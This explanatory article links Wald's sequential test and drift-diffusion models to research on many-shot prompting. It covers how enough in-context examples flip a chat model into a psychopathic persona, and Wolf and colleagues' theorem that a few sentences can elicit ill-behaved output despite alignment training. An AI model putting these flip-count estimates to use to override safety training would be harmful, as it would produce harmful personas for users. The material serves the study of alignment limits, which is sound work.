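# Evidence accumulation to a threshold as a model of when context overrides training

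## What are sequential testing and drift-diffusion, and what does it mean for context to override training?

Sequential tests and drift-diffusion models describe mathematically how a choice between two options can be made from evidence that arrives piece by piece. In both, each piece raises or lowers a running total, and the choice is made when the total reaches a threshold. Statisticians developed sequential tests during the Second World War. Psychologists and neuroscientists adopted drift-diffusion models to explain which option people and animals choose and how long they take. More recently, researchers have asked whether something similar happens in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because enough examples in a prompt can reverse a model's usual answer.

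Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model made by Meta, normally answers No when a user shows it a callous statement and asks whether it would say such a thing. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 example questions and answers before a question like this. Every example answer fitted a chosen persona, such as psychopathy. The fitting answer was Yes for half of the statements and No for the other half, so copying the most common answer would not have helped. The model mostly kept to its usual answers when given few examples, but with enough of them it answered in character and said Yes to callous statements, even though nobody had changed the model itself.

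### What training fixes and what a prompt can change

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). What it computes depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. All sorts of people wrote that text, and a network that predicts it well can continue a cruel character's lines about as readily as a kind one's.

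Post-training comes next and uses far less data. Developers train the network further on conversations that show how an assistant should answer, and often on human ratings of its own answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes some behaviours likely and others rare. It does not necessarily remove the ability to produce the rare ones, so Bigelow and colleagues chose main personas that were improbable at the outset but that the models could act out accurately. A trained disposition is a behaviour that training has made a model's default, such as answering No to a question about a malign trait.

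In-context learning is the other way to change what a model does. It puts new information in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Each worked question and answer in the prompt is called an in-context example, or shot. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of shots, and a many-shot prompt contains dozens to thousands.

Context overrides training when the examples in the prompt make a contrary behaviour more probable than the trained one. The examples don't erase the trained disposition, so the model answers No again in a new conversation with an empty prompt. The word "override" can mislead, though, because training produced both the default answer and the tendency to follow examples.

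### Log-odds and the log-likelihood ratio

Adding up evidence requires a unit, usually the log-odds. When exactly one of two hypotheses, H1 and H2, must be true, the log-odds of H1 is the natural logarithm of the ratio of H1's probability to H2's. Log-odds of zero means the two are equally likely. A probability of 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1, 95% to 2.94 and 99% to 4.60, while the negatives of these values correspond to 27%, 5% and 1%. The probability for log-odds L is 1/(1 + e^−L), which traces an S-shaped curve as L rises.

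On this curve, equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in probability. Going from −4.6 to −3.6 raises a probability from 1% to under 3%, while going from −0.5 to 0.5 raises it from 38% to 62%. Someone who watches only the probability can therefore see little change for a long time and then a rapid rise, even though the evidence is coming in at a steady rate.

An observation moves the log-odds by an amount called its log-likelihood ratio: the logarithm of the probability of that observation if H1 is true, divided by its probability if H2 is true. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% of the time (H1) or 40% of the time (H2). A head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable under H1, and ln 1.5 is 0.405, so each head adds 0.405 to the log-odds of H1. Each tail takes 0.405 away. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, write out the general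 rule, which is Bayes' theorem in logarithms:

log-odds after n observations = starting log-odds + the sum of n log-likelihood ratios

The starting log-odds, b, represent what one believed before the first observation. The simple sum is correct only if the observations are independent given the hypothesis. Each toss therefore adds one term, even if it was photographed ten times.

### Wald's test

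A traditional statistical test fixes the number of observations in advance and decides only after collecting them all. This wastes effort when the first few observations are decisive. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, replaced the fixed number with a stopping rule, and the British statistician George Barnard arrived at the theory independently. The procedure, called the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), keeps a sum of log-likelihood ratios that starts at zero and changes with each observation. The test stops and accepts H1 if the sum reaches an upper bound, or H2 if it reaches a lower bound. Otherwise it takes another observation.

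The bounds follow from the error rates one is willing to tolerate. Let e1 be the probability of rejecting H1 when it is true, and e2 the probability of rejecting H2 when it is true. Then:

upper bound = ln((1 − e1)/e2)

lower bound = ln(e1/(1 − e2))

For the first, let Z be the upper bound before taking logarithms. Every sequence of observations that ends there is at least Z times as probable under H1 as under H2, because sampling stops at that bound only when the ratio of the two probabilities reaches Z. Adding the probabilities of these sequences shows that the probability of accepting H1 when it is true, 1 − e1, is at least Z times the probability of accepting it when it is false, e2. Z is therefore at most (1 − e1)/e2. Wald's approximation sets Z equal to this ratio, which is exact if the sum always lands on a bound instead of jumping past it. The lower bound is derived the same way.

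For the coin, with both error rates at 5%, the bounds are ±ln 19, or ±2.94. Dividing 2.94 by 0.405 gives 7.26, so the test ends when heads or tails leads by 8, the next whole number.

Wald's formula estimates the average number of tosses in a test by dividing the average final sum by the average gain per toss. If the coin really does favour heads, the sum finishes at +2.94 in 95% of tests and at −2.94 in the other 5%, for an average of 2.65. The average gain per toss is 0.6 × 0.405 minus 0.4 × 0.405, or 0.081, so the test takes about 33 tosses on average. With the bound set at a lead of 8, the exact average is 37, because the sum must reach 3.24 rather than the 2.94 the formula assumes. The higher bound also reduces the error rate to 3.8%, below the 5% allowed. Individual tests vary a great deal in length. The shortest possible test is eight identical tosses in a row, which happens less than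 2% of the time.

The log-odds so far started at zero. Suppose instead that the coin came from a bag holding nine tails-favouring coins for every heads-favouring one. The log-odds then start at ln(1/9), or −2.20. With the stopping points still at plus and minus 2.94, it takes a lead of 13 heads to settle on H1 but only 2 tails to settle on H2. Each head carries as much evidence as before, but the log-odds start further from the stopping point for H1.

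Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all tests whose two error rates are no higher than the SPRT's, the SPRT needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, it needs at least 50% fewer observations than a fixed-sample test in many cases. The coin example is consistent with this, since taking the majority of a fixed number of tosses requires between 65 and 70 of them to get the error down to 5%.

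The guarantee concerns averages, so a given test may run long. It also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is exactly right. If the coin is fair, the sum tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the test takes 64 tosses on average to reach a verdict that is wrong either way. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that for some problems like this, where the truth lies between the two hypotheses, the SPRT takes longer on average than the fixed test it was meant to improve on. When observations depend on one another, the inequalities that link bounds to error rates still hold, but the formula for the average number of observations does not.

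### From coin tosses to drift-diffusion

Now let the observations come faster while each one says less: a thousand tosses a second, say, of a coin very slightly off fair. The jagged path of the sum starts to look like a continuous, jittery line. In the limit it becomes the drift-diffusion model, or DDM. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, write the pure form of the model as

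dx = A dt + c dW

where x is the accumulated difference in evidence between the two options. In each instant dt, x gains a steady amount A dt and a random amount c dW, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance c² dt. The steady part grows in proportion to time and the spread of the random part only with its square root, which is why waiting helps: the signal eventually outruns the noise.

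The coin test gives a feel for the parameters if x counts the lead of heads over tails.

| Part of the model | What it stands for | Value for the 60% coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point, x(0) | Any lean towards one option before the evidence begins | 0 |
| Drift, A | Average evidence gained per unit of time | 0.2 per toss |
| Noise, c | Random variation around that average | 0.98 (standard deviation of one toss) |
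| Bounds, +z and −z | The totals at which the process stops | +8 and −8 |
| First-passage time | When the path first touches either bound | 37 tosses on average |

The bounds in this model are absorbing. A path that touches one ends there, and evidence that would have come later does not count. For a process that starts at zero, two formulas give the results that matter most:

error rate = 1/(1 + e^(2Az/c²))

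mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

For the coin, the continuous model's formulas give an error rate of 3.4% and a mean of 37.2 tosses, compared with exact values of 3.8% and 37.0. The continuous model is therefore a good approximation even for a process with fairly coarse steps.

The bounds control the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Widening them from a lead of 8 to a lead of 16 reduces the coin test's error rate to about 0.15% but raises the average number of tosses to 80. The DDM doesn't determine the right setting, which depends on how harmful errors and delays are.

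Drift and starting point can both favour an option. Starting closer to an option's bound shortens the distance by a fixed amount, while a stronger drift towards it keeps helping for as long as evidence accumulates. Experimenters can tell the two apart by how long errors take. If the starting point varies from trial to trial, errors tend to be quick, because most come from trials that began near the wrong bound. Errors tend to be slow when the drift varies, because most come from trials with weak evidence.

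The pure DDM also assumes perfect integration, so a unit of evidence moves x by the same amount whether it arrives early or late. Bogacz and colleagues compare it with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, which adds a term proportional to x. A negative coefficient makes the effect of old evidence decay, so recent evidence counts for more, while a positive coefficient amplifies the effect of early evidence over time.

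### Why the model became standard

Part of the reason is theoretical. The DDM inherits the SPRT's optimality because x is proportional to the sum of log-likelihood ratios. Bogacz and colleagues also showed that four of the five other decision models they examined reduce to the DDM under suitable conditions. The exception is the race model, in which each option has its own counter and the two counters do not interact.

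The remaining support for the model comes from data, above all response times. When people choose between two options under time pressure, many responses are fairly quick and a long tail are slow, and the model's first-passage times have the same shape. In *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024) report 50 years of empirical support from tasks involving perception, memory and judgements of value. The model and its extensions also capture how both accuracy and speed change as a task gets harder. To fit real response times, researchers add a constant for the time taken to see the stimulus and move a hand or an eye, and they usually let drift and starting point vary between trials. That flexibility is a reason for some caution about good fits, and Calder-Travis and colleagues acknowledge continuing debate over how far the model's success extends.

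They also list conditions under which fixed bounds are the wrong design. If the decider doesn't know how strong the evidence will be, lowering the bounds over time can work better, because a total still near zero after a long wait suggests a hard problem on which further waiting will help little. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people do this. There is better evidence that people keep accumulating after they make a choice, which helps explain how they change their minds and means that an absorbing bound is an idealisation even for humans.

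Neuroscientists also found neurons that behave as the model predicts. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and reports the direction with an eye movement. In the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in controlling the eyes, average firing rates climb faster when the motion is stronger and reach a common level just before the eyes move. But averaging over many trials cancels out the random component, so for decades this work showed the drift without the diffusion. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, avoided this problem by recording from up to 203 neurons at once in two monkeys. On single trials the combined signal wandered, and its variance grew over time much as diffusion requires. The signal also carried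 information about which direction the monkey would choose and when.

This is strong evidence that something in the brain tracks a drift-diffusion process. It is less certain where the decision is made. Howard and colleagues cite work showing that monkeys can make such decisions without the lateral intraparietal area, and rodent studies in which neurons fire one after another as evidence accumulates, instead of gradually increasing their firing together.

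Reaching a bound normally determines both when a decision ends and which option is chosen. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) describes an experiment in which two monkeys reported these separately. They were trained to look at a neutral target when they had decided, and then to show their choice with a second eye movement. Largely separate groups of neurons represented the two reports. Yet a single accumulation to a bound accounted well for both the timing and the choices, and did clearly better than a model in which the animals stopped at a deadline set in advance.

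### Who decides when to stop

Those monkeys stopped the display themselves. Bogacz and colleagues call this the free-response paradigm, in which the decider watches the evidence for as long as it likes before answering. In the interrogation paradigm, the experimenter sets the duration and the decider must answer at a signal. Many real tasks fall between the two, letting the decider answer at any time up to a deadline.

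A free-response model needs bounds, because without them the process would never end. The bounds set the accuracy, and the response time varies from trial to trial. An interrogation model can do without bounds because the process stops when a signal arrives at a fixed time T. The answer then depends only on whether x is above or below zero. For an unbiased start, the error rate is the probability that a normal variable with mean AT and standard deviation c√T falls on the wrong side of zero, which shrinks as T grows.

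The optimal rule also changes when the number of observations is fixed. This rule, due to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is to add up all the log-likelihood ratios and pick the side the total favours. The DDM carries out that rule under interrogation and Wald's rule under free response, so it is optimal in both settings. Free response is still much more accurate for the same average number of observations. A free-response test of the coin takes 37 tosses on average and errs 3.8% of the time. If every test uses exactly 37 tosses, the error rate rises to about 11%, because easy runs get more tosses than they need and hard ones get too few.

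In the free-response paradigm, every trial yields a stopping time, and the spread of those times is the best evidence for a bound. In the interrogation paradigm, the experimenter chooses when the decider must answer, so each trial yields only the answer. Repeating this at many durations produces a smooth curve, but that curve alone may not show whether the decider was still weighing evidence when the signal came. A decider can commit privately halfway through and ignore later evidence. To detect this, experimenters must vary the evidence late in the trial and check whether it still has any effect.

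The persona experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used an interrogation design, in which the experimenter decides how much evidence the subject sees before answering. Bigelow and colleagues fixed the number of examples in advance, at 25 values from 0 to 128, and measured the probabilities of Yes and No at the end of the prompt, so a model given 64 examples could not answer the final question after the 40th.

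## What would it mean for a language model to gather evidence up to a threshold?

Bigelow and colleagues explain the persona experiment with the same arithmetic as the coin test. The two hypotheses are that the assistant in the conversation has the persona and that it doesn't. Training sets the starting log-odds b, which are strongly negative for a psychopathic assistant. Each example adds a log-likelihood ratio, and the flip comes when the total passes zero. In Howard and colleagues' terms for the drift-diffusion model, b is the starting point and the average log-likelihood ratio per example is the drift.

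Suppose the log-odds of the persona start at −6, which is a probability of 0.25%. Each example answer that the persona would give 90% of the time and the ordinary assistant 30% of the time adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds. The persona's probability rises to 6% after three such examples, 38% after five, 64% after six and 98% after nine. An answer that both would give equally often adds nothing.

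### Where the mapping strains

Many-shot experiments are interrogation tasks, in which the experimenter decides when the model answers, and the network has no stopping rule of its own. It computes an answer in a forward pass, a single run through a fixed number of layers, which takes as many steps for an easy question as for a hard one. Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them take longer over some questions than others. But Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, found that the length of this reasoning depends more on the amount of material than on the difficulty of the choice. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The reasoning grew markedly with the number of letters and shrank only weakly as the margin between the two targets widened. In a drift-diffusion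 model, by contrast, decision time depends largely on the strength of the evidence.

The probability of an answer changes smoothly as its log-odds pass zero, from 47.5% at −0.1 to 52.5% at 0.1, so the mapping between them does not imply that anything special happens inside the network at that point. Software that always picks the more probable answer will turn this small change into an abrupt flip, while software that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities will show a gradual shift. The "threshold" is therefore the point where the log-odds cross zero, and later evidence can still move them in either direction. An absorbing bound, at which accumulation stops, would be a further assumption.

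Experimenters measure the probability of a Yes or No answer, but the summed evidence is about which persona is speaking, and the two probabilities can differ. With the figures above, the fitting answer would have a probability of 30% under the default and 90% under the persona, so its probability could never exceed 90%, however strong the evidence. It would also pass 50% when the persona's probability was only a third. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the two probabilities are the same. That is reasonable for behaviours that the default almost never produces and the persona almost always does. For other behaviours, the answer's probability could level off at its ceiling, which could be mistaken for a sign that further evidence no longer affected the model's decision.

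Finally, noise makes the path of a drift-diffusion process vary randomly even when the stimulus stays the same, whereas a network given the same prompt twice computes practically the same probabilities. The network's variation comes mainly from which examples the experimenter happens to choose. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages over many prompts and report that it fits those averages better than it fits the raw data.

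### Three claims and what would refute them

People who say that a model accumulates evidence to a threshold may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is additivity, meaning that the model behaves as if each example added something to the log-odds. This claim concerns only inputs and outputs. A sum doesn't depend on order, so if shuffling the same examples changes the answer, strict additivity is false. It would also be false if the same example moved the log-odds by different amounts in two prompts with the same number of examples but different starting log-odds.

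Bigelow and colleagues came close to running this second test. They shifted the starting log-odds by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity. If the effects are additive, steering should change the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the number of examples. Their additive equation's predictions for the combined effects correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on held-out data, but the agreement held only for moderate steering.

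A well-fitting curve is weaker support, because many formulas produce similar curves. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a formula by applying Bayes' rule repeatedly and compared it with three that don't assume Bayesian updating. On small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on synthetic text, all four had a typical error between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average probability. But when the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula did best, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the next best.

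A stronger claim is that the network keeps a running total, an internal quantity that tracks the sum while it processes the prompt. Additive behaviour doesn't require one, because attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, could gather all the examples afresh when the final question arrives. An experimenter could test the claim by letting the final question draw only on the network's internal state at the end of the last example. A running total would be available there, so if the answer went back to the default, that would be evidence against the claim. Behavioural curves can't distinguish a running total from gathering the examples at the end. Xue and colleagues make the same reservation about their integration kernels, which show how strongly the evidence at each position affects the answer and are not estimates of an internal accumulator.

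The strongest claim is commitment, meaning that once the total evidence reaches a bound, later evidence counts for less or not at all. Adding opposing examples after the flip would refute this claim if they lowered the log-odds as much as they would have without the flip. The comparison prompt must be equally long, because each example may have less effect when there are many of them. Opposing examples are more informative than further supporting ones, which may have no effect simply because the answer is already at its ceiling. Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that fitted the persona, so their data don't test commitment.

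### In-context learning as inference over concepts

The theory behind additivity starts from pretraining. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) point out that a document usually sticks to one kind of content. For example, a short biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such text well, a network must infer what kind of document it comes from, which they call the latent concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the network should favour "Polish", because the first two sentences make one concept much more probable than the rest.

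In their theory, the probability of the next word is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt. For any rival to the concept that generated the examples, let r be the average log-likelihood ratio per example in the rival's favour. After n examples, the rival's weight relative to the true concept's has changed by a factor of e^(nr), where nr is Wald's sum of log-likelihood ratios. If r settles at a negative number, this relative weight shrinks exponentially, and the true concept comes to outweigh the rival.

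To prove this, Xie and colleagues make several assumptions:

- The network reproduces the probabilities of its training text exactly.
- Each training document comes from one of a family of hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which an unseen state changes from token to token and determines what appears.
- All the examples in the prompt share one concept, and that concept belongs to the family.
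- The prompt is not impossible under its own concept, and the separators between examples don't strongly favour another.

The separators matter because a prompt is unusual text. Real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each jump can supply misleading evidence. The theorem therefore requires a distinguishability condition, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions when the data come from the first. The KL divergence between the true concept and any rival, summed over the tokens of one example, must exceed a bound on the error from the jumps. If it does, the network's top answer becomes the best answer under the true concept as the number of examples grows without limit.

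Xie and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained from scratch on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with their length. A transformer trained on only one concept gained nothing from examples, and one trained on all five failed when the examples came from new concepts. If the same holds for large models, examples can bring out a behaviour the model learned in training but can't easily create a new one. Even in this setting, designed to match the theory, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%.

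They also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that has to carry everything it has processed in a fixed-size internal state, whereas a transformer can look back at the text. The LSTMs produced the same sort of curve, with accuracy rising as the number of examples grew, and they were more accurate than the transformers.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Xie and colleagues' theory stops at pretraining. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied similar reasoning to behaviour that post-training has made rare. They write the probability that a model gives to any text as a mixture:

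P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight on P₋ before any prompt. Each sentence is scored from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. The theorem requires w to be above zero. It also requires that, whatever text comes first, sentences from P₋ have an average score no higher than some negative value v. Finally, text typical of P₋ must be distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence of it adds on average more than a fixed amount k to the log-odds of P₋ over P₊.

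Then for any margin ε, however small, some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below v + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/k) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof has three steps. First, for texts of n sentences drawn from P₋, the log-likelihood ratio ln(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) averages more than kn, so it exceeds kn for at least one text s. Second, by Bayes' rule, s multiplies the odds of P₋ over P₊ by P₋(s)/P₊(s), so it adds more than kn to the log-odds, which started at ln(w/(1 − w)). Third, as those odds grow, the mixture behaves more and more like P₋ alone. The gap between their expected scores is at most 2 × (1 − w)/w × P₊(s)/P₋(s), which is below ε at the stated length.

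The length is essentially a distance divided by a rate, as in the coin test. Making a behaviour much rarer gives little protection because the weight enters through its logarithm. Wolf and colleagues' experiments on Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/w) and 5 to 20 for k. With a margin of 0.1, these values give a length of two to seven sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would increase the distance by 6.9, which adds fewer than two sentences even at the slowest rate.

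The theorem shows that such a prompt exists, but not that ordinary conversations will contain one. It doesn't cover a behaviour that training has removed completely, because w is then zero. A companion result extends the theorem from one text to most sufficiently long texts typical of P₋, provided the evidence doesn't vary too much between texts.

Another of their theorems shows that if the prompt begins with well-behaved text, the guaranteed length increases roughly in proportion to the length of that text. The model's own well-behaved replies in a conversation have the same effect. In an exact mixture, new evidence for either side always counts, however much has already accumulated. The theory that supports additivity therefore predicts a crossing point but gives no reason to expect an absorbing bound, where the model would commit to one side and later evidence would no longer matter.

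### Do real models meet the premises?

Any model's probability distribution can be split into two components, but it is much harder to know whether one of them stays ill-behaved and distinguishable from the other after every possible prompt. Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B chat with a stand-in, a copy trained to be disagreeable, and estimated k at about 20. Training a copy on a single behaviour may make it more extreme than anything in the original, which would inflate the estimate. Still, the fitted parameters implied that the chat model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, and it did change at around that point. The same method gave a k about a fifth as large for the model before post-training, so Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training may make a behaviour both rarer and easier to distinguish.

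Wolf and colleagues show that the argument also holds under weaker distinguishability than the theorem assumes, where the evidence per sentence shrinks with length n in proportion to n^−η, with η below 1. The total evidence then grows as n^(1−η), the same form that Bigelow and colleagues use for examples that have less effect with repetition. If the total levelled off, the guarantee would fail for any behaviour that started far enough below zero.

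The theorem requires only that the model be a mixture for Bayesian updating to hold. Bayes' rule then follows from the definition of conditional probability, even if sentences depend on one another and on their order. The simple sum also requires examples to be independent and interchangeable.

Language models don't meet that requirement exactly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of it. If a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin, its probability of heads on toss 51 should equal its probability of heads on toss 100, averaged over the tosses it might generate in between, because generated tosses contain no new information. They report violations in some settings for models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, the predictions held steady over short runs of generated data but drifted over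 longer ones.

The deviations tend to favour recent evidence. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 tosses in which the chance of heads switched from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating produced a curve of roughly the right shape, but a version that gradually discounts old tosses fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in the letter task, where discounting earlier evidence can only do harm. When the models answered directly, the last letters had far more influence than those in the middle, and on average the models did little better than guessing, and often worse.

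The size of the updates is unreliable too. In *BayesBench* (2026), models given up to 100 coin tosses usually moved their predictions in the right direction, but small models moved too little and larger ones often became far too confident. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more coherently. The two findings may not conflict, because the 2025 study examined models without post-training and measured beliefs about propositions rather than predictions of coin tosses.

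Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, while modern reasoning models can compute the correct probabilities exactly and stay consistent over more than ten observations. In the letter task, reasoning made the weights nearly equal. But Bigelow and colleagues measured direct answers, for which additivity is at best an approximation. Additivity may hold better for averages than for single prompts. Filbry and colleagues cite work by Chlon and others in which models are Bayesian only on average over different orderings of the context.

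The premise of unlimited context matters less. Every model has a context window, a maximum length of text it can process at once, and Wolf and colleagues note that a short enough window would in theory protect the trained behaviour. But two to seven sentences fit easily into any modern window. A longer prompt helps only if the network can use what is in it. In the letter task, direct answers got worse as the sequence grew from 20 to 60 letters, even though the winning letter's lead also grew.

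### Rival accounts

Examples could change a model's behaviour without acting as evidence for a hypothesis. One proposal is that a forward pass imitates gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce error. The weights stay fixed, but the examples affect the output as if the network had taken a few training steps on them. Another is that the network copies using induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. A third possibility is that trained behaviour weakens in any long prompt, regardless of content.

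| Account | Same examples in a new order | Neutral text of the same length instead | What determines the effect of one more example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding up evidence | Same answer | No flip | How much better it fits one behaviour than the other |
| Gradient descent | Same answer if the steps use all examples together; possibly different if they use one at a time | No flip | How far the network still is from getting it right |
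| Copying | Same answer, unless the copying favours recent text | No flip | How closely it matches the final question |
| Length alone | Same answer | Flip | How many tokens it contains |

Changing the order of the examples is a popular test, but it doesn't distinguish these accounts well. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) uses it to argue against gradient descent, which ignores order when each step averages over all the examples. LLaMA-7B's outputs varied across ten orderings of eight news-classification examples. That result also counts against a simple sum of evidence, since a sum ignores order too.

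A better test would compare prompts with the same number of examples but different starting log-odds. In a basic classifier trained by gradient descent, each example's effect on the model is proportional to the remaining error, so it is large while the model is wrong and shrinks once the model is right. By contrast, an example's log-likelihood ratio doesn't depend on what the model currently favours. Gradient descent could also explain how a model learns a task that was absent from its training, which is hard to explain as inference over existing concepts. But most of the supporting work concerns shallow models such as linear regression in synthetic settings, according to *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023).

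Copying has direct experimental support. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), disabling induction heads removed almost all in-context learning from small networks made only of attention layers. The evidence was only suggestive for networks that also contain feed-forward layers, as large language models do. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) used similar experiments on a larger scale to argue that a mostly separate set of components, function-vector heads, drives in-context learning. These heads produce a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate, which is closer to inferring a concept than to copying a word.

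In the persona experiment, copying the most common answer wouldn't have worked, but the network could still have copied the answers to the earlier questions most similar to the last one. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) tested small transformers for this and found only a weak correlation between their outputs and a similarity-weighted average of the example labels. The networks seemed to compute a summary of the evidence suited to the task. Copying is also compatible with adding up evidence, because additivity describes behaviour and induction heads are a mechanism that might produce it.

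Length alone can't explain why the answers come to fit a particular persona. If long prompts only weakened the trained disposition, the model should drift towards guessing, or towards the same answers whichever persona the examples showed. But its answers fitted the persona almost perfectly after enough examples. Length may still contribute. Xue and colleagues had models play a series of ten letter games in one conversation and told them after each whether they had been right. The models' answers became less accurate and more confident as the conversation went on. An experimenter could measure the contribution of length by pairing each many-shot prompt with an equally long prompt of neutral questions and answers, and checking how far the neutral prompt moves the log-odds.

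## How many examples should it take to flip a trained disposition?

The persona that started at log-odds of −6 and gained 1.1 from each answer passed zero between the fifth answer and the sixth. The calculation is a distance divided by a rate. If the starting log-odds are b and every example adds the same log-likelihood ratio, ℓ, the log-odds after N examples are b + Nℓ. Setting this to zero gives the flip count:

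N* = −b/ℓ

A behaviour that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 has log-odds of −6.9. It takes 7 examples to flip if each adds 1 to the log-odds, and about 69 if each adds 0.1. A developer who wanted to double the number of examples needed could make the behaviour a thousand times rarer, at 1 to 1,000,000, or halve the evidence each example adds.

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives theoretical grounds for expecting the log-odds of the right task to grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Its theorem concerns a network trained on a mixture of tasks and then given independent examples of one of them. The log-odds grow the same way in Xie and colleagues' theory, but this theorem tolerates imperfect training and guarantees success after a finite number of examples.

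The assumptions are fairly mild. Text on either side of a separator must be roughly independent, and every token must have some minimum probability under every task. Every task must also have some minimum probability before the prompt begins. Otherwise b could be minus infinity, and no number of examples would be enough.

The formula of Wolf and colleagues contains the same quotient, ln(1/w)/k, and good behaviour in their model falls along an S-shaped curve centred at that number of sentences. The formula's other terms cover the further distance to a point where hardly any of the trained behaviour is left. They also consider software that draws n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, which adds ln n to the distance because a bad answer gets through only if all n are bad. Choosing among 100 answers adds 4.6, which is only about five more examples if each covers a distance of 1.

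### When some of the examples disagree

Suppose a share q of the examples supports the contrary behaviour and the rest oppose it equally strongly. The average gain per example is then qℓ − (1 − q)ℓ, or (2q − 1)ℓ, and the flip count becomes:

N* = −b/((2q − 1)ℓ)

For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the factor 2q − 1 is 0.2. Compared with a context where every example supports the contrary behaviour, flipping the trained disposition takes 25% more examples if 90% of them support it, twice as many if 75% do, and five times as many if 60% do. At 50%, the evidence cancels out and the trained behaviour stays.

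This helps explain a finding that might seem to count against evidence accumulation. Wies and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing the labels in the examples with random ones barely affected performance. With two labels, random labelling makes q equal to a half, so the labels provide no net evidence and the model keeps its starting preference, which was already right for an ordinary task.

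The factor 2q − 1 assumes that all examples have equal weight. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) adopts this assumption for experiments that put wrong answers at chosen positions among correct ones. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) drops it and distinguishes the share of examples an experimenter alters from the share of the evidence those examples effectively supply. An example's weight may depend on its position, its wording and how closely it resembles the final question. If opposing examples make up a quarter of the prompt and each has twice the weight of any other example, for instance, their effective share is 40%, and 2q − 1 drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

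Some models don't flip even when all the examples agree. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the accuracy of GPT-3 models fell to chance but not below it when every example had a reversed label. Larger models fell below chance, which means they had adopted the reversed labels. Small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also gave the reversed label only about half the time. When q is 1, the formula implies that any behaviour with a non-zero starting probability must eventually flip. Either these prompts were too short or the models were not adding up the evidence in this way.

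### The belief-dynamics model

Bigelow and colleagues start from the same sum, but in their version each new example counts for less than the last, and the experimenter can move the starting point by steering. In the summary of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they describe steering as a nudge to the model's prior tendency.

The model compares the persona with its complement, which is everything that isn't the persona. The persona's probability is the sigmoid of its log-odds. At one point in the derivation, the paper negates the log-odds inside the sigmoid, which contradicts its own definition, but the final formula follows the standard convention.

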